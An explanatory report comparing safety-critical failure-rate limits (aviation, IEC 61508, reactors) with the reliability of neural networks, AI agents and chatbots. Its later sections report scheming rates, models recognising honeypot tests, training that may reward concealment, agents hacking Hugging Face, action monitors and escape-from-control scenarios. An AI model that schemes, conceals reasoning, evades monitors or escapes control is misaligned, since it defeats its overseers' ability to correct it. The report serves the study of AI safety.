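# Can learned AI systems be as reliable as safety-critical engineering demands?

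## What failure rates do safety-critical systems have to meet?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, car brakes and radiotherapy machines. Since no such system can be made never to fail, regulators limit how often it may fail, often with a number, and set stricter limits when the possible harm is worse. For civil aircraft, the strictest limit is about one failure in a billion hours of flight.

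Engineers worked out these limits for machines made of physical parts, and later found ways to include software that people write line by line. A learned system's behaviour comes from a model fitted to data, today almost always a neural network, and no engineer wrote the rules that the model follows. People disagree about whether a learned system can be as reliable as an aircraft or a reactor, and much of the disagreement is about what the existing limits mean and what they apply to.

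### What a failure rate measures

The *reliability* of a system is the probability that it works without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Its *failure rate* is how often it fails per unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile, a query, or a demand (an occasion on which the system has to act). Engineers also count *nines*. A system has k nines if its probability of failure is 10⁻ᵏ, so 99.9% success is three nines. The count is convenient, but it leaves out the unit of exposure and means very little without it.

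A component's failures per hour equal its probability of failure per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour, so two components that each fail once in a million demands can have very different hourly failure rates. An emergency valve that has to close about once a year fails roughly 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, which is below the strictest aviation limit. An image classifier that handles ten images a second meets 36,000 demands an hour, so it fails 0.036 times per hour, or about once every 28 hours, which is 36 million times the limit.

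Experts also compare failure rates without putting them in the same unit. The U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. The 5% is per image, but the report gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, so the two figures don't show how large the gap is. It is certainly enormous. If the 10⁻⁹ is per hour, a system that gets 5% of images wrong could meet it only by classifying no more than one image about every 5,700 years.

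*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large airliners, covers failures that matter only in one phase of a flight, such as the landing. For these, the manufacturer calculates a probability per flight and divides it by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Dividing by the actual flight time would let the maker of an aircraft that flies ten-hour routes meet the same limit with a landing system ten times as likely to fail.

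A failure rate also depends on the *operational profile*, engineers' term for the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in use. A camera system that reads airport signs might miss one sign in ten thousand at a dry desert airport and one in a hundred in driving snow. If the profile changes, the old failure rate no longer applies.

A system's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The FAA counts malfunction as well as loss of function. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* adds unintended function, and says that both malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss. Pilots can see that a blank altimeter has failed, but they may trust one that shows a plausible wrong altitude and fly into a hill. A neural network nearly always produces some output, so unless engineers build in a way for it to abstain, most of its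 failures will be plausible but wrong outputs.

### The limits in four industries

Safety engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. The National Academies consider a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in that setting. People accept more risk from a military aircraft than from the same aircraft in airline service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than airline passengers do now.

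Each industry turns this idea into classes of its own. The FAA grades *failure conditions*, which are states of the aircraft with a given effect, whatever combination of faults caused them. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes a general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, with four *safety integrity levels* (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Each level has one set of numbers for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that act more often or all the time. Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has its own levels, ASIL A to ASIL D. Nuclear regulators look at the *core damage frequency*, the estimated rate at which accidents of all kinds would damage the reactor core. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one benchmark for it, and advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed a stricter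 one for new plants.

| Industry | Class | Limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft (FAA) | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ per flight hour (for reference only) | One failure condition |
| | Major: significant loss of margin, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | One failure condition |
| | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | One failure condition |
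| | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | One failure condition |
| Electronic safety systems (IEC 61508) | SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand, or 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour | One safety function |
| | SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand, or 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour | One safety function |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand, or 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour | One safety function |
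| | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour | One safety function |
| Cars (ISO 26262) | ASIL B (recommended) and ASIL C | below 10⁻⁷ per hour | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal |
| | ASIL D | below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal |
| Reactors | U.S. benchmark | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | All core damage at one reactor |
| | IAEA advisers, new plants | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | All core damage at one reactor |

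The numbers have to be read together with the last column, because the limits differ in their units and in what they count. Part of the gap between aviation's 10⁻⁹ and nuclear power's 10⁻⁴ comes from the units, since a year has 8,760 hours and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. The reactor figure also covers every way of damaging the core, while the aircraft figure applies to one failure condition out of many. If an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total is 10⁻⁷ per hour, about ten times the hourly rate for the reactor.

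The same arithmetic connects the two sets of SIL numbers. They differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year. A function that runs continuously and fails 10⁻⁹ times per hour has about a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing over a year.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The aviation figure dates from the 1960s, when the British Civil Aviation Authority was writing the safety requirements for Concorde. The FAA sets out the reasoning in an appendix:

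1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. About 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. So the probability of a severe accident from system faults should stay below 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. To check a total like that, someone would have to analyse every system on the aircraft together, which proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions.
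4. It shared the budget out equally: 10⁻⁷ divided by 100 is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each condition.

The European version of the guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, follows the same steps and states that the third, the assumption of a hundred conditions, was made "arbitrarily". If the British authority had assumed a thousand, the limit would be 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 10⁻⁹. The starting point was also just the accident record of the time, because the aim was only that systems in new aircraft shouldn't cause serious accidents more often than systems in existing aircraft did.

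The safety record has improved much since then. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for jet airliners of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, from all causes, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying. This measure differs from the accident rate per hour in step 1, but as a rough guide, a regulator starting from today's record would probably arrive at a limit at least ten times stricter. The FAA has kept the old values because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service.

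Suppose an aircraft type sells 1,000 units and each flies 60,000 hours, for 60 million hours in all. A failure condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would occur an average of 0.06 times over the fleet's life. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure to happen to any aircraft of the type. But a hundred conditions at the limit would cause an average of six catastrophes, so the method only gives a good record if most conditions are well below it. The FAA warns that its numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A calculated rate of 10⁻⁹ also doesn't show compliance if experience suggests that the failure can happen anyway.

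### The limits apply to functions, and parts are much worse

Airliner manufacturers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however good it is, and design the aircraft so that no single failure is catastrophic. They reach rates below one catastrophic failure in a billion hours by ensuring that several parts would have to fail together to cause one. No single part has to be that reliable, and the FAA generally won't accept a claim that one is.

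In an FAA example, one component fails 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour and another fails 10⁻⁶ times per hour. Over a 2.5-hour flight, their probabilities of failure are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If the two fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same flight is the product, 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. That rate is one-twentieth of the limit, even though both components are fairly ordinary.

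The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so two channels with the same flaw don't count as redundant. It also limits how much a reliable part can compensate for an unreliable one. If two failures together would be catastrophic and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the other must occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.

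A neural network inside a larger system can fail far more often than 10⁻⁹ per hour if something independent catches its errors. But a network whose failure alone would bring down the aircraft would break the rule on single failures, even if it had a good test record.

### Why software has no failure rate on paper

The multiplication above works for *random failures*, such as a bearing wearing out or radiation damaging a chip. Nobody can predict which bearing will fail next, but the failure rate across thousands of bearings is steady enough to measure.

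Software failures are *systematic*, meaning that they come from design flaws rather than wear and recur whenever the same conditions do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. A fresh copy of the program has the same flaw. ISO 26262 defines a systematic failure as one that only a change to the design, documentation or other relevant factors can eliminate.

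For this reason aviation engineers normally assign software a level of development rigour instead of a failure probability. According to the FAA, designers of simple systems can find their mistakes by exhaustive testing, but a complex system has too many states, some of which nobody can list. Its developers therefore have to show that they worked in a way that finds and removes errors. DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance for software, has five levels. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, has to meet 71 objectives for planning, requirements, reviews and tests; Level D software, whose failure would have only minor effects, has to meet 26. Similarly, a SIL in IEC 61508 sets a numerical limit on hardware failures and a set of methods that software developers should use.

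Level A software has no stated failure rate, although it is commonly misread as having one of 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that failure probabilities were left out of the guidelines on purpose. Level A and the 10⁻⁹ rate are linked only by severity, in that a catastrophic effect requires programmers to meet Level A and hardware engineers to meet 10⁻⁹. The belief that Level A work produces software good enough to use alongside 10⁻⁹ hardware rests on engineering judgment and decades of service, and nobody has confirmed it by measuring a rate that low.

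### Components with no requirements to trace

This kind of assurance depends on tracing code back to requirements. Engineers write a requirement for the system, break it down into software requirements, then write code for each one and test the code against it. An auditor can pick any line of a Level A program and ask which requirement it implements.

Engineers can write a requirement for a neural network, such as "detect every No Entry sign within 85 metres", but they can't trace it to specific lines of code. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights set by a training algorithm, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Code coverage, a standard check that the tests have exercised every part of a program, also becomes uninformative, because a single image can run practically all of the code that computes the network's output. The National Academies conclude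 that the established safeguards against systematic failures are generally incompatible with machine learning that isn't driven by a specification. Careful process still matters when collecting data and running tests, but it can't show that somebody put every part of the network there for a stated reason, as it can for ordinary code.

So the weight shifts to measurement, and a learned component ends up needing the number that ordinary software never had. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to demand both a development level and a numerical target. His definition of the target starts from an apparent obstacle. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic: the same input always gives the same output, right or wrong. Its errors are as systematic as any software bug. But the inputs arrive more or less at random from the operational profile, so the errors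 turn up at random too. Pai defines the probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), summed over every input x for which the network's answer is incorrect.

Pai applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft gets close to a No Entry sign. Losing the warning has only minor severity, since the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Based on an analysis of everything that could cause this loss, the learned component can miss at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ signs per flight. An average flight encounters two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, in effect the limit for each sign. Even for this class of failure, the mildest that has a limit, the learned component needs between three and four nines of reliability per sign.

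Khlaaf is much more sceptical about numbers of this sort. She argues that measuring the safety of software through random failures is technically infeasible, and that it also fails to uncover the design problems behind systematic ones. Her main target is engineers who apply methods for worn-out parts to AI, and Pai's definition escapes that charge because the chance in it comes from the inputs. Still, part of her objection sticks. The formula needs P(x), a description of how often each input occurs. For a camera that looks for one type of sign on airport taxiways, a team could plausibly collect data that approximate it. For a general-purpose language model nobody knows how to write it down, and Khlaaf regards the missing description of operating conditions as the reason why nobody can properly evaluate the risks of such models. (A language model usually also picks its words partly at random,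 so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. That adds a second source of chance and does nothing to fix the first problem.)

### What a clean test record is worth

If a team does have a fair sample from the operational profile, and the system passes all n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The chance of passing every trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, the system would pass every trial less than 5% of the time.

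A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a claim of at most 0.3% failures per trial, which falls short of 99.9% reliability. Pai's sign detector would need about 15,000 signs in a row without a miss to support a miss rate of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴. One miss would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and the number of signs needed to roughly 24,000. By the same rule, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years, so nobody certifies an airliner to that rate by test flights alone.

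The trials also have to be independent. The detector in Pai's example uses twelve successive images of each sign. If glare spoils one image, it probably spoils the next, so the twelve images are closer to one trial than to twelve. The system also has to stay the same throughout. If a team retrains the network after 14,000 signs without an error, that record, strictly speaking, applies only to the old network.

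A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its evidence includes test results, failure calculations and the history of how engineers built the system. For each hazard, it gives reasons to believe that the remaining risk is tolerable. The National Academies stress that the argument holds only while the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered.

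## How low would the failure rate of a high-stakes AI system have to be?

No industry standard sets a tolerable failure rate for a general-purpose AI system, but the reasoning behind the aviation limit can produce one. Decide how many catastrophes would be tolerable over some period, estimate the system's total exposure over the same period, and divide:

highest tolerable failure rate = tolerable number of catastrophes ÷ total exposure.

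People will tolerate fewer catastrophes the worse each one is. Exposure depends on how much people use the system, and can be enormous for AI because a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once.

### Thirty thousand agents

An *AI agent* is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

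Together they run for 720,000 agent-hours a day, or about 263 million a year. The airliner fleet in the earlier example flew 60 million hours over its whole life, which the agents pass in twelve weeks. If each agent failed catastrophically at the aviation rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the platform would have a catastrophe about once every four years.

That might be tolerable if the catastrophe were a lost week of research, but developers worry about much larger harms. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Keeping such events to one in a thousand years on Anthropic's platform alone would require a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹² per agent-hour. With ten times as many agents, the limit would be 4 × 10⁻¹³, and counting other companies' agents toward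 the same one event per thousand years would lower it further.

Anthropic also counted more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 45 per agent-hour if both figures describe the same agents. At that rate, a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour allows about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per decision. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked one decision in 47,000, or about one per 1,000 agent-hours. That is about a million times the aviation limit, but a block isn't a catastrophic failure. Some blocks are probably false alarms, and many of the blocked actions may have been fairly harmless. The figure also leaves out any harmful action that the monitor let through. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

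Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that individual agents rarely misbehave but that the consequences of a single decision could grow with automation. If the consequences do grow, the tolerable failure rate will have to fall even if the number of agents stays the same.

### A chatbot with a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users who each send it 20 queries a week. (The 20 is an assumption, and the results scale with it.) That makes 20 billion queries a week and about a trillion a year. With nine nines of reliability per query, the chatbot would fail 20 times a week. To fail only once a decade, it would need a failure rate of 10⁻¹³ per query, or thirteen nines of reliability.

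Harmless queries, such as requests for recipes, don't need thirteen nines of reliability, though. Suppose that one query in ten million asks for something that could help to kill thousands of people, such as working instructions for a biological weapon. The chatbot then faces about 100,000 dangerous requests a year, so allowing one failure a decade means a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per dangerous request. If only one in a thousand of the people asking could use the answer to carry out an attack, and only those failures count, the allowable rate rises to 10⁻³.

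The same tolerance can therefore require thirteen nines or three, depending on how many queries are dangerous and how many of the people sending them are capable. Both fractions in the example are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. The arithmetic also understates the risk from the chatbot, because someone who wants a dangerous answer can keep rewording the request until a version works. These demands therefore don't arrive at random the way airport signs do.

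### Limits for the worst outcomes

For human extinction, people have proposed limits on the total probability rather than on the rate per hour or query. The best-known figure comes from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in atmospheric nitrogen and kill everything on Earth. Arthur Compton, a project leader, supposedly decided that he would quit if the chance was above three in a million. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* repeats the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, published the essay in December 2025 as the personal view of its author, who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil.

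The historical evidence for the story is weak. The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later objected that ignition was impossible, not merely improbable. If Bethe was right, three in a million measured at most how much the physicists trusted their calculation.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors adapted the figure to AI. They proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends with people losing control of it, and Tegmark put it above 90%. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked developers to show that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million. He likens this to what reactors have to meet, but it is a thousand times stricter than the limit on core damage that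 the IAEA's advisers proposed for new plants, though losing control of AI could be far worse than a damaged core. Russell's limit comes to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per agent-hour when spread over a year's agent-hours on Anthropic's platform. Supporting it from experience alone would take 300 million years of operation without a failure, by the rule of three.

MIRI's engineer reaches a similar conclusion with a *risk matrix*, a grid that plots the yearly likelihood of each harm against its severity. In the colour-coded matrices that oil and gas companies use, a risk in the orange zone is tolerable only while the company schedules and carries out repairs, and a risk in the red zone can lead it to shut down a whole plant. The largest yearly risk that these companies routinely accept from a single source is, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. For extinction by AI, the engineer uses the median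 answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording. That risk is so far into the red zone that the usual matrix has no cell for it.

MIRI's engineer admits that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The survey answer covers a whole field rather than one project in one year, and the matrix ignores the benefits of AI. The likelihood also comes from a poll of opinions, whereas a refinery would have decades of equipment records. But even if the experts exaggerate by a factor of a thousand, the risk would be 5 × 10⁻⁵, about 17 times Compton's figure. The engineer's remedies lead to about the same number. An international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research might cut it by another factor of 10.

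Whether three in a million is strict depends on whether the risk is measured for one person or for everyone. For one person, it is a small fraction of the yearly risk of dying in a car crash, which the engineer puts at about 1 in 10,000 for Americans. For a population of eight billion, it amounts to 24,000 deaths on average, not counting the people who would never be born.

### What developers have committed to

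No major developer appears to have adopted a limit of this kind. MIRI's engineer knew of none that had published even an estimate of its *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all the safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describes their purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, but an engineer can't derive a failure rate from either phrase.

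Companies publish numbers for things other than failure rates. OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a level of severity but no probability. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company set a target for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). That target limits how long a known problem can continue, but not how often problems occur or how many the monitors miss. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory safety rules, but those rules would depend on a model's capabilities.

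*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

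The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They call for developers to clean up training data, attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models run) to find gaps, store records where no agent can alter them, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also admitted that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relied heavily on security and sandboxing. Whether several layers of protection are enough depends on how often they all fail together, a figure that an aircraft manufacturer would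 have to supply.

### Arguments for looser limits

As the chatbot example suggests, few of a model's errors can do irreversible harm. When a coding agent introduces a bug, it can usually try again after the tests fail. A developer could accept errors in 1% of ordinary tasks and concentrate on a short list of things the model must never do, such as copying itself to an outside server or helping to build a weapon. That is a much easier target than thirteen nines of reliability on every task. But it works only if someone writes the list in advance and small errors stay small when agents build on each other's work for weeks.

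The right standard may also be the reliability of whatever the AI replaces. A system that reads X-rays can save lives without being perfect if it misses fewer tumours than the radiologists who would otherwise read them. Where people already do the job, this standard is often much looser than aviation's, but current models can still fall short of it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models had met the research group's employee standard on its own real tasks, although that result measures the quality of work and is little evidence about the risk of catastrophes. The comparison is also harder when one model replaces thousands of people, because all its copies may make the same mistake, while employees make different mistakes at different times.

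Industries also accept very different risks. NASA tolerates a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, about 1,200 times Compton's figure, and MIRI's engineer puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1%. Astronauts know the odds and volunteer, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have never agreed to the risk, so they are more like people who live near a nuclear reactor.

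Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that companies should be held to this much rigour yet. AI risk management is young, and he thinks research on it could easily take decades to mature. He therefore argues that companies should make rough commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with products. He wants critics to worry less about missing justifications and more about how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions. On this view, a limit of 10⁻⁹ that nobody can check adds little. But a company can learn only from failures it survives, so the approach suits frequent, moderate harms better than the rare ones that the strict limits are for.

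### Does misalignment have a failure rate?

A model is *misaligned* if training has given it goals, or habits that work like goals, that its developers didn't intend. Such a flaw is a systematic failure. Every copy of the model has it, and it can cause harm whenever conditions trigger it.

This makes an average rate ambiguous. If the 30,000 agents average 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per agent-hour and fail independently, one of them fails about every four years. If they instead share a flaw that the same event triggers in every copy, all 30,000 fail together about once every 114,000 years. The average rate is the same in both cases, but a company could probably contain one failing agent and might well be unable to contain 30,000.

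Pai's definition of failure probability, the total probability of all the inputs that a network gets wrong, covers misalignment in principle. The trouble is that the inputs that matter most may be situations like a real opportunity to escape human control. Nobody knows how often these will arise, and the answer changes whenever companies give models more access. Nobody knows what a given model would do in them, either. A rough calculation needs both:

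P(catastrophe in a year) = P(the model has the flaw) × P(the triggering conditions arise that year).

If the first probability is 1% and the second is 10%, the yearly risk is one in a thousand. When the trigger is an event in the outside world, running 30,000 copies instead of 3,000 doesn't change that risk. Unlike the failure rate of a bearing, the 1% expresses how unsure the developers are about whether the model has the flaw, much as the physicists were unsure whether a reaction was possible.

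Some misaligned behaviour happens often enough for its rate to be measured. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, mention work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, which cut the rate of *scheming* (covertly pursuing unintended goals) from over 10% to under 1%. That is real progress, but what it implies about the remaining risk depends on what changed inside the model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, discussed an internal OpenAI model that had such serious problems in July 2026 that the company took it offline for a time. He thinks that learning from incidents can work if developers use them to find the underlying problem. If developers only patch each incident, the number of incidents falls, but the goal that caused them may remain.

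### Hidden failures and first attempts

Reliability engineers distinguish *evident failures*, which operators notice during normal operation, from *hidden failures*, which they notice only when they need the part. MIRI's engineer gives the example of a flat tyre, which drivers notice at once, and a flat spare, which they may not discover until they need it. Evident failures can still kill people, but operators at least know that something needs fixing.

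Industry handles hidden failures by testing for them. If a shutdown valve sticks at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test it every T hours, it is stuck about λT/2 of the time. With λ = 10⁻⁵, that is 4.4% for a yearly test and about 0.4% for a monthly one. The formula works because a valve that would stick in an emergency would also stick in a test.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a *honeypot*, a simulated situation in which the model has an apparent reason and opportunity to misbehave. But models can sometimes recognise a test, and then passing it is weak evidence of how they behave outside it. Training a model until it passes can make things worse, because the training may reward either honesty or better concealment, and both produce the same score. MIRI's engineer worries that this turns evident failures into hidden ones. A partial defence in OpenAI's guidelines is that automated graders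 shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so that training doesn't push the model to disguise it.

Engineers sometimes build things that have to work on the first real attempt, such as an instrument for a spacecraft that no one can repair. They specify exactly what the instrument should do and in which conditions, predict how it will behave, and compare the predictions with test results. A surprising result is a warning even if the instrument passes, because it means the engineers have misunderstood something.

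Some alignment researchers think that AI far more capable than today's would need this kind of engineering and that nobody knows how to do it. An AI that could found and run a company would be valuable because its owners couldn't specify what it should do each day. Its first chance to do irreversible harm would come in the real world, under conditions that no safe test had reproduced.

One reply is that the specification only has to cover what the AI must not do, and the law already contains a long list of prohibitions. That helps with narrow ones, such as never giving out the recipe for a nerve agent, where developers can say fairly precisely what counts as a failure and test many examples. It helps less with "don't break the law", because no one knows how to build a network that obeys that rule by design, or how to check that a network will keep obeying it in unfamiliar situations. Another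 reply is that capabilities grow gradually, so developers can correct each generation before the next. This works for problems that get gradually worse, but a goal that leads to harm only once a model has enough power to act on it would give no warning in earlier generations.

### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case could in theory deal with all this, since it can combine tests with arguments about the system's design and how people will use it. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. Engineers in mature industries start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly defend the decision to release a finished model, on the grounds that its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. Feakins and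 colleagues write that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

They also find a gap in the reasoning. Proponents recommend safety cases for AI because they have worked in other industries, but that reason fails if the AI versions leave out the techniques that made them work. One specific complaint is that a published template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, and gives no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Another is that a proposal implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems, when a more capable and more opaque system probably needs a careful organisation even more.

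The York authors propose that developers keep a log of hazards and eliminate or reduce each one. British regulators require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The York authors also suggest something like the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, and see the levels that AI companies use to decide which safeguards a model needs as a possible precursor. Those levels only partly resemble SILs, because they depend on what the model can do and don't limit how often the safeguards may fail.

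The paper doesn't propose such a limit. Its worked example is a diagram that starts from the goal that a model "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and branches down to the evidence, where the results are placeholders such as "X%". The paper also says that many quantitative methods will probably work poorly for AI this unpredictable.

OpenAI has since moved towards the York position by asking for safety cases during training and reviews at later stages. But AI developers can only partly meet the demand for careful design, because nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour to particular design decisions. Aerospace engineers can calculate why a thicker fan blade survives a bird strike. AI developers who remove text about weapons from the training data can expect a safer model, but they have to test it to find out how much safer. They rely heavily on tests of the finished model partly because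 of the technology itself, and better knowledge of safety engineering wouldn't change that.

Other critics would drop safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues at York cite Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should simply collect evidence. They also cite Bowen and co-authors, who complain that a company needs only one compelling argument before testing can stop. The York authors reply that this describes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a system. In a proper safety case, gathering evidence is the main work, and Britain's Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing its equipment for as long as it is in service. This answers Bowen's complaint about testing better than Greenblatt's worry about reasoning, because the company that writes the case also chooses the evidence and profits from approval, and a standard of "safe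 enough" gives an outside reviewer little basis for rejecting the case.

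## How often do language models and AI agents fail in ordinary use?

In ordinary use, users may phrase requests carelessly, tools may time out and tasks may be hard, but no one is trying to make the model misbehave. Even so, the best AI agents of spring 2026 failed about one task in five on benchmarks of general office work. That is 0.7 nines per task, while the limits worked out above for high-stakes systems start at about three nines.

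Most of those failures, such as a wrong answer to a research question, would do little harm. A fair comparison with safety limits also requires the rate at which agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Testers published the first sizeable counts of such actions in summer 2026, and nearly all of them come from tests in which the agent's task was to hack something.

### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

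*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA consists of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code, and the study used the 165 questions in its validation split. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings or issuing refunds in a database. The study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24.

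The authors, who work at Princeton University, treat reliability as more than a low failure rate. They borrow four properties from safety-critical engineering:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Every model attempted every task five times.
- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. The team reworded each task five times, with the typos and abbreviations of real users, changed date formats and field names, and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls.
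- Predictability is whether an agent's confidence matches its results. After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule, such as paying the wrong refund, and how much harm that could do. GPT-4o, an older language model, judged the transcripts.

The overall reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately because an average would hide catastrophic failures in an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

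On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on τ-bench. On GAIA, all the new models were noticeably more accurate, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The Princeton team concludes that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability.

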